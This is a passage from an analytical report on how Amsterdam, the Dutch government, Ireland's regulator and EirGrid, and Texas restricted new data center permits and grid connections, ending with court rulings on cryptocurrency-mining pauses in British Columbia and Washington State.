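Amsterdam's council adopted its policy on December 17, 2020, four and a half months after its freeze had expired. The policy looked like an extension of the freeze, because the city said it would cooperate with new projects only if developers aimed to complete them after 2025. It reasoned that the projects it already knew about would meet demand until then.

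But the city did not adopt a zoning plan to match the policy. It could enforce the policy only when it owned the land and could write conditions into the lease, or when a project needed an exception to the existing zoning plan. A developer with its own site in a business zone and a design that followed the existing plan was still entitled to a permit. The policy was therefore a de facto moratorium only for projects that needed city land or a zoning exception. According to Gemeente Amsterdam, nobody proposed a new data center after the policy took effect, apart from plans the city already knew about. Both the policy and the shortage of land and power may have contributed to this.

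One of the known projects could get its permit because the city had let the freeze lapse. On December 3, 2019, almost five months after the announcement, a developer applied to build three data center towers on the Plimsollweg, in the port. The freeze should have obliged officials to hold the application. They granted the permit on November 6, 2020, after the freeze had ended and six weeks before the council adopted its policy. The towers will have a combined connection of 99 MW, about two thirds of the capacity that all the city's data centers had under contract in 2024. Microsoft will use the whole site.

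The lapse does not fully explain the permit. The towers were taller than the zoning plan allowed, so officials had to grant an exception. According to Stibbe, the law lets a city judge for itself whether a project that conflicts with the zoning plan is good planning. Amsterdam could probably have refused the design as submitted, although the developer might then have applied again with lower buildings.

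The project was already very hard to stop when opponents organized against it. Five civil society groups wrote to the province in December 2025, arguing that the towers would take grid capacity from homes and businesses and that a functioning democracy should be able to reconsider old decisions. The responsible minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan, told parliament in April 2026 that the towers would affect other development. But the developer had reserved its grid capacity before the shortage began, and she knew of no way to revoke the permit unless new legislation applied. Reconsidering such decisions could also raise questions of compensation. An appeal against the separate environmental permits was still pending.

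NVM Business' *Hoe de Nederlandse AI-infrastructuur met vallen en opstaan vorm krijgt*, a real estate magazine article, reported that the country's largest AI data center was under construction in the same port district while about 600 companies and institutions in Amsterdam waited for a power connection. The article appears to be referring to these towers.

### The national stop on hyperscale data centers

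The Dutch national government had long let municipalities and provinces decide where to put data centers. It changed course after a dispute over Meta's plans for a 166-hectare data center near Almere. The municipality approved the plans, but residents protested, and the Senate blocked the sale of state-owned land Meta needed. In December 2021 a new coalition government said that hyperscale data centers took too much of the country's renewable energy for the social and economic value they brought.

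On February 16, 2022, the planning minister, Hugo de Jonge, issued a national preparatory decision that froze permits for hyperscale data centers. Ministers can do this while preparing rules that municipalities must follow in their zoning plans, but a national freeze lasts only nine months. His *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (2022) covered data centers larger than 10 hectares with an electrical capacity of 70 MW or more. Separate buildings counted as one data center if they functioned as a whole. The freeze took effect on the day of publication and applied only to applications filed afterward.

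The national restriction on hyperscale data centers exempted two municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, where large data centers already stood and where the government preferred to put new ones. Companies could still apply to build in either place, so the government was mainly deciding where hyperscale data centers should go.

The permanent rules were not ready when the first nine-month preparatory decision expired on November 16, 2022, so the minister took a second that day and a third in August 2023. The permanent rules took effect on January 1, 2024, after more than 22 months of temporary freezes. The time limit was a weak constraint because the minister could renew a freeze on the day it expired.

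In a letter published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official gazette, De Jonge had told parliament that officials would process the held applications once the freeze ended. Most would have been refused, because the planned rules would permanently block permits for hyperscale data centers whose owners had applied after February 16, the first day of the freeze, as the ministry explained in a June 2022 memo (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2022).

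The size definition has turned out to be the ban's main weakness, because the ban applies only to data centers that exceed both limits. The Plimsollweg towers easily exceed the electrical limit but have a built area of only 2.2 hectares. They draw 45 MW per hectare, compared with 7 for a site at both limits. At the towers' density, a developer could build about 450 MW before reaching the 10-hectare limit. The definition suits the low, sprawling campuses of the 2010s much better than tall buildings full of AI chips.

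Members of parliament asked whether the developer had split the project into three towers to avoid the ban. The minister replied that the split was irrelevant, because the three towers together were far below 10 hectares. She confirmed that the ban would not apply if the developer filed the same plans in 2026. By then, parliament had adopted a motion asking the government to tighten the criteria, according to the Directie Ruimtelijk Beleid's *Nota ter akkoord op beantwoording schriftelijke vragen* (2026), a planning ministry memo.

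### From a 670 MVA budget to a ban

Amsterdam's council began asking for stricter rules in mid-2021, months after adopting the policy. On October 18, 2023, TenneT announced that the high-voltage grid in the province was full. About three weeks later the council took a second preparatory decision covering the whole city.

This freeze had a large exemption. Gemeente Amsterdam's official notice, *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023), says that the city could still approve existing projects up to a total of 350 MVA if they fitted the revised policy. Projects beyond that limit had to serve a demonstrable Amsterdam interest. The exemption was more than twice the capacity that the city's data centers had under contract, so most of the projects the city knew about could continue.

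Having learned from the first freeze, the council published a draft zoning plan on December 28, 2023, only seven weeks after the vote. According to Peutz, publishing a draft plan allows a freeze to last beyond its first year. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen* (2025) answers the objections filed by Global Switch, Equinix, Switch and the Dutch Data Center Association.

In April 2025 the mayor and aldermen went further and proposed banning all new data centers and expansions. NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025) reported that they wanted to keep the land and grid capacity for other priorities. Computable reported that the ban would end in 2035. The council adopted the zoning plan on June 12, 2025 (Gemeenteraad van Amsterdam, *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam*, 2025). Unlike a preparatory decision,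 the plan was open to appeal.

The city calls its new rule "no, unless". Developers can still request an exception, but only for sites in Weesp or one of the four clusters. For a site in a cluster, they must have applied or begun formal talks before December 28, 2023. The allowance for growth, which had fallen from 670 MVA to 350, is now zero.

Like the national rules, the ban has two size limits and covers only data centers that exceed both. Its limits are 2,000 square meters of floor space and 5 MVA of electrical capacity. A 2,000-square-meter building might hold 300 racks of AI chips, which at 30 kilowatts each would draw 9 MW, nearly twice the electrical limit. The zoning ban would still not cover it, because it does not exceed the floor-space limit, although the city says it will assess small data centers individually.

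Such a building would have trouble getting power anyway. TenneT expects to have no room for new large connections until about 2032, and since April 2024 national rules have let grid operators give priority to housing, schools, health care and emergency services, but not to commercial data centers. For the next few years, the zoning ban will mostly block projects that the grid shortage would have blocked anyway. Its main effect will come later, when it keeps data centers from claiming the new capacity that TenneT and Liander build. The city also expects the limit on growth to eliminate the need for three substations, which would take up about 21,000 square meters of land.

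Other municipalities have followed. Zaanstad, just north of Amsterdam, took a preparatory decision in December 2023, six weeks after Amsterdam's second, according to Gemeente Zaanstad's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2023). It took another in June 2025. But construction has not ended. In the summer of 2026 the regional environmental agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, proposed to grant Equinix a permit for a new data center in Amsterdam, according to its *Ontwerpbesluit ter inzage gelegd* (2026). The agency also approved an EdgeConneX data center in Schiphol-Rijk, one of Haarlemmermeer's four permitted areas.

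### How much control the cities gained

Monstadt and Saltzman consider the two cities international pioneers and credit the policies with making clear where data centers may go, but they are much less impressed with the cities' control over what data centers consume. The new rules left existing sites largely alone, and all the region's operators still expected to grow. Monstadt and Saltzman spoke to only three officials, and their interviews ended in 2023, so they could not assess the 2025 ban. But other evidence supports their view that the cities have controlled data centers' locations better than their consumption.

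For example, an operator can meet the efficiency rule's limit of 1.2 while its customers run wasteful servers, because power usage effectiveness does not measure how efficient the computers are. Colocation companies, which rent space to many customers, told Monstadt and Saltzman that they could only advise tenants to replace old machines. The rule on waste heat had produced only pilot projects, such as heating for 1,400 student homes and a swimming pool. The heat is usually between 30 and 40 degrees Celsius, too cool for most uses without a heat pump, and few neighborhoods have the pipes to receive it.

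Limiting data centers to a few areas also made land there much more valuable. The price of land for data centers rose from €200–400 per square meter in 2017 to €1,500–1,700 in 2022 and 2023. Rising demand probably explains some of the increase, but the restrictions still rewarded those who already owned permitted sites, including established data center companies.

Haarlemmermeer used the 2019 freeze to gain a legal power it had lacked. Amsterdam's council spent the year writing a policy it could not fully enforce, and the 2025 ban has since overtaken that policy. An industry source in DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* called the freeze unnecessary in hindsight because "nothing has really changed since" in terms of policy. That criticism is unfair to Haarlemmermeer but closer to the truth for Amsterdam.

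Neither city gained control over what data centers' computers are used for. When asked what Microsoft would run in the Plimsollweg towers, Boekholt-O'Sullivan told parliament that the government had no information, because no law requires a data center's customers to report how they use it.

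## Refusing grid connections: Dublin from 2021 and Texas in 2026

In 2019, Dutch law obliged grid companies to connect data centers, but in 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), gave Irish grid companies grounds to refuse them. The CRU considered and rejected a moratorium on new data center connections, and instead set criteria for judging each application. Within weeks, EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs Ireland's high-voltage grid, began telling developers that it would connect no new data centers in Dublin until at least 2028. Texas also stopped approving data center connections, in August 2026, but its governor announced the pause publicly.

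### Why Dublin ran short of power

Data centers' share of Irish electricity demand kept rising during the halt on new grid connections in Dublin. It rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the CRU, and reached almost a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres account for almost one quarter of Irish electricity usage* (2026).

EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) estimates that Ireland's total electricity demand grew by about 20% in ten years. On rough figures, data centers account for all of that growth. If total demand in 2015 is set at 100 units, data centers used 5 and everyone else used 95. By 2024, data centers used about 26 units and everyone else about 94.

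Ireland's grid is also small, with peak demand of about 7,500 MW for the whole island. It has no alternating-current link to the rest of Europe to steady it when a large plant or customer suddenly disconnects. In The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*, EirGrid compared one 60 MW data center to the city of Kilkenny. By mid-2021, EirGrid had already agreed to supply about 1,800 MW of data centers and had applications for another 2,000 MW.

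Most of these projects were in Dublin. In the 1980s the state built two 400-kilovolt lines to the capital from the Moneypoint power station on the west coast, which gave Dublin far more capacity than it needed at the time. Data centers later used much of it. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a guide by the law firm Matheson, puts 97% of the country's data centers in Dublin.

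Ireland therefore had too few power plants to meet demand comfortably, and Dublin had too few lines and substations to carry much more power. RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future* reports that EirGrid issued seven amber alerts in twelve months, warning that spare generation was running low. Data centers were only one cause, since EirGrid also attributes its recent supply problems to new power plants that won contracts but were not delivered as planned. But a data center draws power around the clock, including on the winter evenings when spare generation is lowest, so the regulator had good reason to worry about adding another 2,000 MW.

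### The regulator's three criteria

In June 2021 the CRU asked for comments on three options. It could do nothing, which it expected to cause shortages. It could impose a moratorium, which would have excluded data centers as a class, much as British Columbia later excluded cryptocurrency miners. Or it could tell the grid companies to judge each application by new criteria.

It chose the criteria, in a direction of November 23, 2021, numbered CRU/21/124. Data Centre Review's *CRU issues new criteria for data centre grid connection applications* (2021) quotes the regulator as calling this a "balanced decision which protects security of supply while facilitating growth". It left open the possibility of a moratorium later. EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the lower-voltage grid, now had to consider:

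- whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid, meaning one without room for more demand;
- whether the developer could provide dispatchable generation or storage on site, at least equal to the data center's demand;
- whether the data center could reduce its use of grid power when the operator asked.

The location criterion addressed the shortage of lines, and the other two addressed the shortage of power plants. A data center in Cork with its own gas engines might satisfy all three. The same design in west Dublin would relieve the national shortage of power plants but could still overload the local network.

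The CRU could do this without a new law because the Electricity Regulation Act 1999 allows it to set the terms on which grid companies must give customers access. It may also have had a legal reason to avoid a general moratorium. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes that EU law specifies the grounds on which a grid company can refuse a connection, and that the company must give objective reasons. Individual refusals based on published criteria fit that requirement better than a ban on a whole industry.

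The direction applied to developers who had not yet signed a connection contract, according to Capacity's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland’s 23bn data centre market*, while those who had signed could keep building. Capacity put the industry's size at around 900 MW, with another 255 MW under construction. If the 1,800 MW that EirGrid had agreed to supply is measured on the same basis, data center capacity could roughly double without any new contracts. The CRU still expects data centers' electricity use to rise from 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 14.6 in 2034 on existing contracts alone.

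### How the criteria closed Dublin

EirGrid, rather than the direction itself, closed Dublin to new data centers by treating the whole greater Dublin area as constrained. Just before Christmas 2021, it started notifying operators that new facilities there could not be connected until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid* quoted industry sources who called this an "effective moratorium". EirGrid then confirmed publicly that it would connect no new data centers in Dublin "for the foreseeable future" and would consider applications elsewhere case by case.

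In a 2022 written answer to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, a minister said that the direction "did not impose a moratorium on data centres" and had only told the grid companies to apply criteria. That described the document accurately, but nearly all customers wanted to be in Dublin, and a developer serving them could not pass the location test by improving its design.

Developers had trouble elsewhere too. Grid companies issued few connection offers to data centers over the following four years, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres*, by the market research firm DC Byte, found that only one project that received an offer after 2021, EdgeConneX's DUB04 and DUB05, had come online. DC Byte blames the strict criteria and the long uncertainty about how to meet them, which it says together "functioned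 as a de‑facto moratorium".

The regulator's choice made the halt harder to notice and harder to end. A moratorium would have needed a start date, a definition and probably an expiry date. EirGrid's position in Dublin instead depended on its assessment of the network and could last as long as the network stayed full. The regulator did ask EirGrid for a report every six months on how well the measures were working, according to RTÉ.

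EirGrid has since said in documents for the government that data centers had "exhausted" the capacity of the Castlebaggot substation in west Dublin before construction finished, according to RTÉ. Castlebaggot is one of only seven stations that feed the local networks of greater Dublin. The Irish Times (2026) reported in January that the area had no capacity left for "major housing expansion". The documents support EirGrid's refusal to accept more data centers, but they also show that EirGrid and the other grid company had promised data centers too much capacity.

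### The industry's objections

The industry mainly complains about delay. In The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (October 2026), a lobbyist warned that slow grid connections deter developers from investing in Ireland and said the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems. A change of policy could speed up decisions and give developers clearer terms, but it could not quickly give Dublin new high-voltage lines.

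Developers had a better argument about uncertainty. The CRU published its criteria in 2021 but did not propose a detailed replacement until February 2025. In the meantime, a developer might buy a site, design a power plant for it and still not know whether the plant would satisfy EirGrid. The CRU partly accepted this criticism in its later policy, which promised to look at the details of each application and its location "instead of the current broader regional approach".

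The criteria did not apply to factories, so critics could object, as they did to New York's mining law, that the rules singled out one use of electricity. The CRU's best defense is that data centers caused nearly all of the recent growth in electricity demand and have applied for far more capacity than any other industry.

### South Dublin's attempt at a ban

South Dublin County Council, whose area includes the western suburbs where many of Ireland's data centers stand, tried to go further. In June 2022 it adopted a development plan for 2022 to 2028 that did not permit new data centers in any zone.

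The Office of the Planning Regulator, which checks local plans against national policy, objected because a county-wide ban contradicted national and regional policies promoting Ireland as a location for data centers. Peter Burke, the junior minister responsible for planning, then issued a binding direction that South Dublin restore data centers as a use planners could consider in certain zones.

The minister could restore a developer's right to apply for planning permission, but this did not add grid capacity. The council's plan was due to run until 2028, the earliest year EirGrid expected to connect new data centers in Dublin. The ban would therefore have added little for most projects, which already could not get a grid connection. It would have made more difference to developers who had a connection contract but no planning permission, and to those who planned to operate without the electricity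 grid.

The national government overruled elected councilors who openly banned data centers, but it let a grid company refuse connections across a larger area on technical grounds. A technical refusal is easier to reconcile with a policy of attracting technology companies, because the government can say that it wants the projects and is waiting for grid capacity.

### Gas as a way around the electricity grid

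Some developers asked for gas connections instead. Irish officials call a data center "islanded" if it runs on its own gas engines or turbines and has no grid connection. An islanded 100 MW site running at 80% of capacity would emit more than 300,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year at a typical gas plant's emission rate.

The government disapproves of these sites but does not prohibit them. Its policy is that islanded data centers powered mainly by fossil fuels are not in line with national goals, and the CRU repeated this in December 2025. But Matheson points out that the CRU's decision added no rules for gas connections. The policy gives officials a reason to discourage an application, but it is a weaker obstacle than the electricity criteria, which let EirGrid end one.

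The regulator has since begun to worry about the gas supply as well. It found that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large gas-fired power plants or 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). That is more homes than Ireland has. If a large gas plant produces about 400 MW, the 17 sites would average roughly 140 MW each. The regulator warned that it would be hard to find enough gas for everyone in extreme cold. Its answer is to offer data centers cheaper gas if they let the network interrupt their supply.

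Interruptible gas supply protects households, but it conflicts with the reason for requiring on-site generation. The electricity grid needs those plants most during a cold, windless winter week, which is also when the gas network is most likely to cut them off. A plant that stores oil as a backup fuel could keep running, at greater cost and with higher emissions. Otherwise, the 2021 criteria will have moved part of the shortage from the electricity network to the gas network.

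### The decision of December 2025

On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced its 2021 criteria with a fuller policy, CRU/2025236. The new policy applies only to data centers that apply from that day on, and earlier applicants stay under the 2021 criteria. Its requirements depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power its contract allows it to draw from the grid.

| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | New renewable electricity |
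|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | Behind the meter, matching the site's full capacity | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | On site or nearby, matching the site's full capacity, with its own grid connection | 80% of annual demand |

For a large site, the power plant is separate from the data center. It has its own connection and meter, it sells into the wholesale market, and EirGrid decides when it runs. The data center buys its electricity from the grid like any other customer. The plant is meant to replace the capacity that the data center uses, so the developer may still need separate backup generators for its computers. Several data centers can share one plant, but none can draw more power than the plant's completed capacity covers.

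In return, a data center that complies does not have to obey emergency orders to reduce its demand. The regulator had considered requiring flexible demand but decided that the generation rule was enough. This decision gives developers certainty, which banks and cloud companies value highly, but it gives up a cheap way to relieve strain on the grid. AI training tolerates short outages, so building a power plant is an expensive way to avoid pausing it for a few hours.

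The renewable electricity must come from new projects in the Republic of Ireland that receive no public subsidy. Developers can build wind or solar farms themselves or sign contracts with companies that will. A data center has six years from connection to reach 80%. If it misses the target, EirGrid can reduce the data center's maximum import capacity to the level its renewable supply supports, or end the contract, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026).

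Under this process, a developer cannot split a large project into small ones to qualify for the easier rules, or move capacity from one site to another. Anyone converting a factory into a data center must meet the data center requirements, so buying an old industrial site with a large connection no longer avoids the policy.

Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, welcomed the decision, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. Other companies were less pleased, as The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reported. Matheson criticized the contract terms for power plants tied to data centers. Ireland pays power plants to be available, and a new plant can normally win a ten-year contract for these payments, but a plant tied to a data center can only win one-year contracts,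 which makes it harder to finance. The regulator wants to avoid paying for ten years for a plant whose data center never opens.

### What a 100 MW site would need

EirGrid published a worked example for a 30 MVA data center, which it treats as drawing 30 MW. The same method gives the requirements for a 100 MW site.

A 100 MW site that uses 80% of its capacity on average needs about 701,000 megawatt-hours a year (100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). New renewable projects have to supply 80% of that, or about 561,000 megawatt-hours. An Irish wind farm produces about 35% of its theoretical maximum over a year, so each megawatt of wind capacity yields about 3,066 megawatt-hours. The site would therefore need 183 MW of wind capacity, or about 37 turbines of 5 MW each.

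Next, the developer has to show that the site's 100 MW is covered when the grid is short of power. The regulator de-rates each power plant, which means counting it at less than its full capacity to allow for the times when it is unavailable. A gas turbine counts for 86.3% of its capacity and a wind farm for only 5.6%, because the wind may not blow on the evening when the grid needs it. The 183 MW of wind therefore counts as about 10 MW. Gas turbines have to cover the other 90 MW, which takes 104 MW of turbine capacity.

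The answer changes if the grid cannot take all the wind farms' output. EirGrid sometimes orders wind farms to reduce production, and its second example assumes they lose 30% of their output this way.

| For a 100 MW data center | No credit for wind | Wind farms at full output | Wind farms losing 30% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms needed for the 80% rule | – | 183 MW | 261 MW |
| Capacity credited to wind | – | 10 MW | 15 MW |
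| Gas turbines needed | 116 MW | 104 MW | 99 MW |

A developer therefore has to arrange 287 to 360 MW of new power plants for a 100 MW data center. The renewable rule hardly reduces the need for gas turbines, whose capacity must in every case roughly match the data center's demand. A site that opens before its wind farms are ready would presumably need the full 116 MW at first. But the turbines need not run all the time, because EirGrid will use them only when there is market demand for their power. This is the arrangement's main environmental advantage over an islanded site.

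The requirements would be hard for the industry as a whole to meet. EirGrid found interest in another 6 gigawatts of data centers, enough to double Ireland's peak demand. Sixty sites of 100 megawatts, which add up to 6 gigawatts, would need about 11 gigawatts of new wind farms, roughly twice Ireland's current wind capacity.

The developer must also have a complete planning application for the data center before a compulsory first meeting with EirGrid. It must identify its power plant and wind farms, which apply separately for grid connections, and the power plant needs full planning permission before it can apply. Before the developer accepts a connection offer, the data center must have full planning permission that can no longer be legally challenged. A zoning ban like South Dublin's would therefore block an application at the first step.

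### Where the new policy allows a connection

The 100 MW site still could not be located in Dublin, because EirGrid will not process an application in a constrained area. In May 2026 it declared greater Dublin "fully constrained", this time without suggesting a year when that might change.

The reason is partly the generation rule itself, which requires developers of new data centers in Dublin to build generators that EirGrid cannot yet connect. When a power line fails, for example because a tree falls on it, every nearby generator sends a surge of current toward the fault. Circuit breakers have to interrupt that current, and each can handle only so much. In Dublin the surge could already exceed the limits of some breakers, and every new power plant on the local network would make it larger. EirGrid therefore cannot accept new generators there until it has built more 400-kilovolt lines.

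*Re-balancing the digital bargain*, an analysis by the law firm Philip Lee, reports that some companies saw the location test as a continuation of the Dublin moratorium. They appear to be right about Dublin, but the new policy allows slightly more capacity than the old one elsewhere. EirGrid thinks it could connect 50 to 100 MW in each of three areas around Galway, Limerick and Cork. The total of 150 to 300 MW is at most 5% of the 6 GW that developers are interested in building.

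Even these connections may be slow. Many of the substations already have years of repairs and other connections scheduled, and EirGrid advises developers to assume that those substations can take new customers only from the mid-2030s.

It also wants a solution to a newer problem, which is that data centers switch to their own batteries almost instantly when the grid's voltage dips, so hundreds of megawatts of demand can disappear at once. On a small grid, this can unbalance supply and demand enough to endanger the whole system. EirGrid adds that AI data centers might cause further trouble because their power use rises and falls quickly, as one would expect when thousands of chips work in step. Its estimate of 300 MW assumes that the industry fixes the first problem and that new sites do not add others.

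No grid company appears to have offered a data center a connection under the new policy yet. EirGrid published its process on May 20, 2026, about seven weeks after the regulator's deadline. An offer takes about seven and a half months if the power plant and wind farms already have connection offers, and up to 18 months if they do not. A developer who applied on the first day could expect an offer in early January 2027 at the earliest. Developers of sites below 20 MVA apply to ESB Networks instead, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026).

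The policy may also change before anyone benefits from it. The Irish courts have been asked to review it, and EirGrid warns that developers who apply in the meantime do so at their own risk.

In the longer term, the Irish government hopes to locate data centers near sources of power instead of bringing the power to Dublin. Its Large Energy User Action Plan of January 2026 proposes "green energy parks" close to renewable generation, mostly from 2030. The regulator had asked for such a plan, and Arthur Cox agrees that these questions belong in national planning more than in grid connection rules.

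### The Texas audit

Texas had much more room for data centers than Ireland, but also many more applicants. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection. None of the projects could move forward until they finished the audit.

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives as the reason that ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its record peak demand. About 90% of this was for data centers. Most of these requests are probably speculative, but if a tenth of the data center demand were real, it would still add about 43 gigawatts, close to half the record peak.

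ERCOT could not tell how many power plants and lines Texas would need without knowing which projects were serious. It had already planned to audit some of them, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). Abbott's order changed the timetable and added questions, and the audit grew to as many as 300 projects.

Developers have to disclose:

- the tax breaks, grants and other public money they receive or expect;
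- how much electricity and water they will use, and where they will get it;
- how they will limit noise, light and traffic for their neighbors;
- who owns and controls the project.

This list is much broader than the Irish criteria, which concern only the energy system, but it is less exact. Ireland specifies how much generation a 100 MW data center must provide. Abbott's order covers how much of its own power a project supplies and its progress in building or buying generation, but sets no minimum. ERCOT must refuse a project that fails to comply with state law or with the requirements set by ERCOT and the commission, so the order's effect will depend largely on what those requirements are.

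Having its own power plant does not exempt a site that also wants a connection to ERCOT's grid. The audit doesn't cover a site that never connects, because it is not in ERCOT's queue. But such a site usually needs an air permit for its turbines, and Abbott had also ordered a pause on state approval of environmental permits for data centers. Texas therefore held up both usual ways to power a new site for some months, while Ireland had still allowed data centers to generate their own power from gas.

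The pause soon led ERCOT to postpone Batch Zero, its first attempt to study a large group of applicants together instead of one at a time (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast.

Part of the pause has ended. Environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), but this does not give developers a grid connection. In August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). By early December, neither ERCOT nor the commission appears to have announced its completion. A developer with its own turbines can therefore resume progress sooner than one that depends on the grid.

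Abbott is leaving office, so if the audit continues into the new year, his successor may have to decide what to do with it. The Texas pause would be simple to lift, because it is based on a governor's instruction and the projects are waiting only for a review. In Dublin, new data centers would have to wait for the 400-kilovolt lines even if a minister wanted to admit them immediately.

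## How courts have treated stops on computing facilities

Courts have ruled on only a few stops on computing facilities, and most of the rulings concern cryptocurrency miners. They have let governments pause new mining operations and charge miners higher rates where a statute clearly gave them the power. Governments have done worse when they skipped a step the law required or had no clear power to act. American courts are only starting to hear cases about data centers, including one about a project that a city approved and its voters then prohibited.

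### British Columbia's pause on mining connections

In December 2022 the Canadian province of British Columbia stopped connecting new cryptocurrency mines to the grid for 18 months. EirGrid had also withheld grid connections in Dublin, but the British Columbia cabinet's order named four large projects to be paused. Conifex Timber, which owned two of them, went to court.

Conifex is a forestry company that wanted to move into computing. In April 2022 it had applied to connect two 150 MW sites to the network of B.C. Hydro, the publicly owned utility that supplies about 95% of the province's electricity. The utility had agreed to study both connections. The pause did not cover another Conifex site, which was further along and would start at only 3 MW.

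B.C. Hydro's long-term plan projected a surplus of electricity until about 2031, but the plan used data from before the rush of applications from cryptocurrency miners. The utility gave evidence that the mines asking to connect would use 16 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 1.5 million homes. Conifex's two sites would use about 2.5 million megawatt-hours, more than twice as much as any existing customer site.

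A utility in British Columbia must serve its customers "without undue discrimination". Conifex argued that the cabinet had broken this rule by singling out one use of electricity. It also argued that the provincial utilities commission could not excuse B.C. Hydro from serving a customer without first holding a hearing, and the commission had held none.

Justice Tammen dismissed the case in February 2024. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC Supreme Court upholds temporary “freeze” on cryptocurrency interconnections* (2024), the decision would have effects beyond cryptocurrency. In *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously agreed with him. It considered only whether the cabinet could reasonably conclude that it had the power to order the pause, not whether the pause was wise.

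On discrimination, the appeal court distinguished between who customers are and how they use electricity. The utilities commission had once rejected a cheaper rate for poor households because poverty is a personal characteristic. But it had approved a special rate for ships drawing power in port because they formed a class with distinctive needs. The court treated miners as a separate class because they use vast amounts of power almost constantly.

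Conifex replied that it would pay for its own connection, so it could not raise anyone else's costs. That payment would cover the wires, but B.C. Hydro might also have to build power plants or buy more power to meet the extra demand, which could raise everyone's rates.

The court's reasoning has a weak point. In May 2024 Conifex told B.C. Hydro that it now wanted to use both sites for AI and that this required no change to its connection requests. If that is correct, an AI data center can use electricity in much the same way as a mine, and the pause distinguished between them by what their computers did. The argument about electricity use would then justify pausing both, but not only the mines.

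The judges had a second reason that avoids this problem. The legislature had authorized the cabinet to direct the commission, which must obey "despite any other provision" of the utilities law. The cabinet could therefore act for its own policy reasons without showing that miners were a special class. The judges relied on the same clause to reject the objection about the hearing, which would have been pointless if the commission had to obey anyway.

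Justice Tammen had also remarked that the cabinet could order a pause, but that a "complete moratorium" would need legislation. In May 2024 the legislature gave the cabinet express power to regulate electricity service to miners. The cabinet used this power on June 28, the day the first pause ended, to stop the same projects for another 18 months. In October 2025 the province announced that it would make the ban on new mining connections permanent, and that AI companies and other data centers would compete for a limited supply of electricity.

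### Higher rates for miners in Washington State

Grant County, Washington, has some of the cheapest electricity in the United States. In the summer of 2017, its public utility district said it had received requests for 1,500 MW of new service, mostly from miners, when its average load was 600 MW. The miners thought the district had exaggerated. In August 2018, the district responded to the requests with a new rate for "evolving industries" and a separate queue that put miners behind its traditional customers.

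The district assigned an industry to this class by considering three risks:

- new regulation could make the industry unviable;
- the industry depended on the value of a single unproven product;
- the industry's existing and requested demand exceeded 5% of the utility's load, or about 30 MW.

If the miners failed or left, other customers would have to pay for the equipment and power the district had bought to serve the miners. Rider A in New York dealt with the same risk through deposits and prepayments. Grant County instead set a new rate for miners. According to the public radio reporter Tom Banse, the rate would rise in three stages to 13.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for small miners and 7.9 cents for large ones.

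Several miners sued in federal court. In 2019 Judge Rosanna Malouf Peterson refused to block the rate while the case continued. She thought the miners were unlikely to show that it was discriminatory or arbitrary, according to a copy of the ruling published by vLex. An appeals court upheld her refusal. In *Blocktree Properties, LLC v. Public Utility District No. 2 of Grant County* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington dismissed all the miners' federal claims.

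The most important of these was that the district had taken the miners' property without due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees. To bring such a claim, a company must first identify something it is legally entitled to keep. The miners suggested their investments, a fair rate, and freedom from rates so extreme that they amounted to confiscation, but Peterson rejected all three. The rule against confiscatory rates, for example, protects utilities that a government forces to sell too cheaply, not their customers.

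Peterson added that setting a rate is a legislative act. A legislature does not owe an individual hearing to everyone affected by a general rule. The district had still discussed the rate at eleven public meetings. The miners replied that the rate applied only to them, so the district had really made a decision about particular companies. Peterson saw some merit in this argument, but Supreme Court precedent since 1908 has treated rate-setting as legislative.

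The miners also relied on the constitutional rule against burdening trade between states, arguing that their industry could not survive if every utility copied Grant County. Peterson answered that the rule prevents states from favoring local businesses, and does not guarantee that an industry will profit or even survive. The county charged miners from Washington the same rate as miners from elsewhere.

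Peterson dismissed the miners' claims under Washington law without deciding whether the rate was fair, and left them free to bring those claims again in state court. The claims would have been hard to win there too, because the state's supreme court held in 1978 that customers have no enforceable right to fair rates from a public utility district.

### New York's refusal to renew Greenidge's permit

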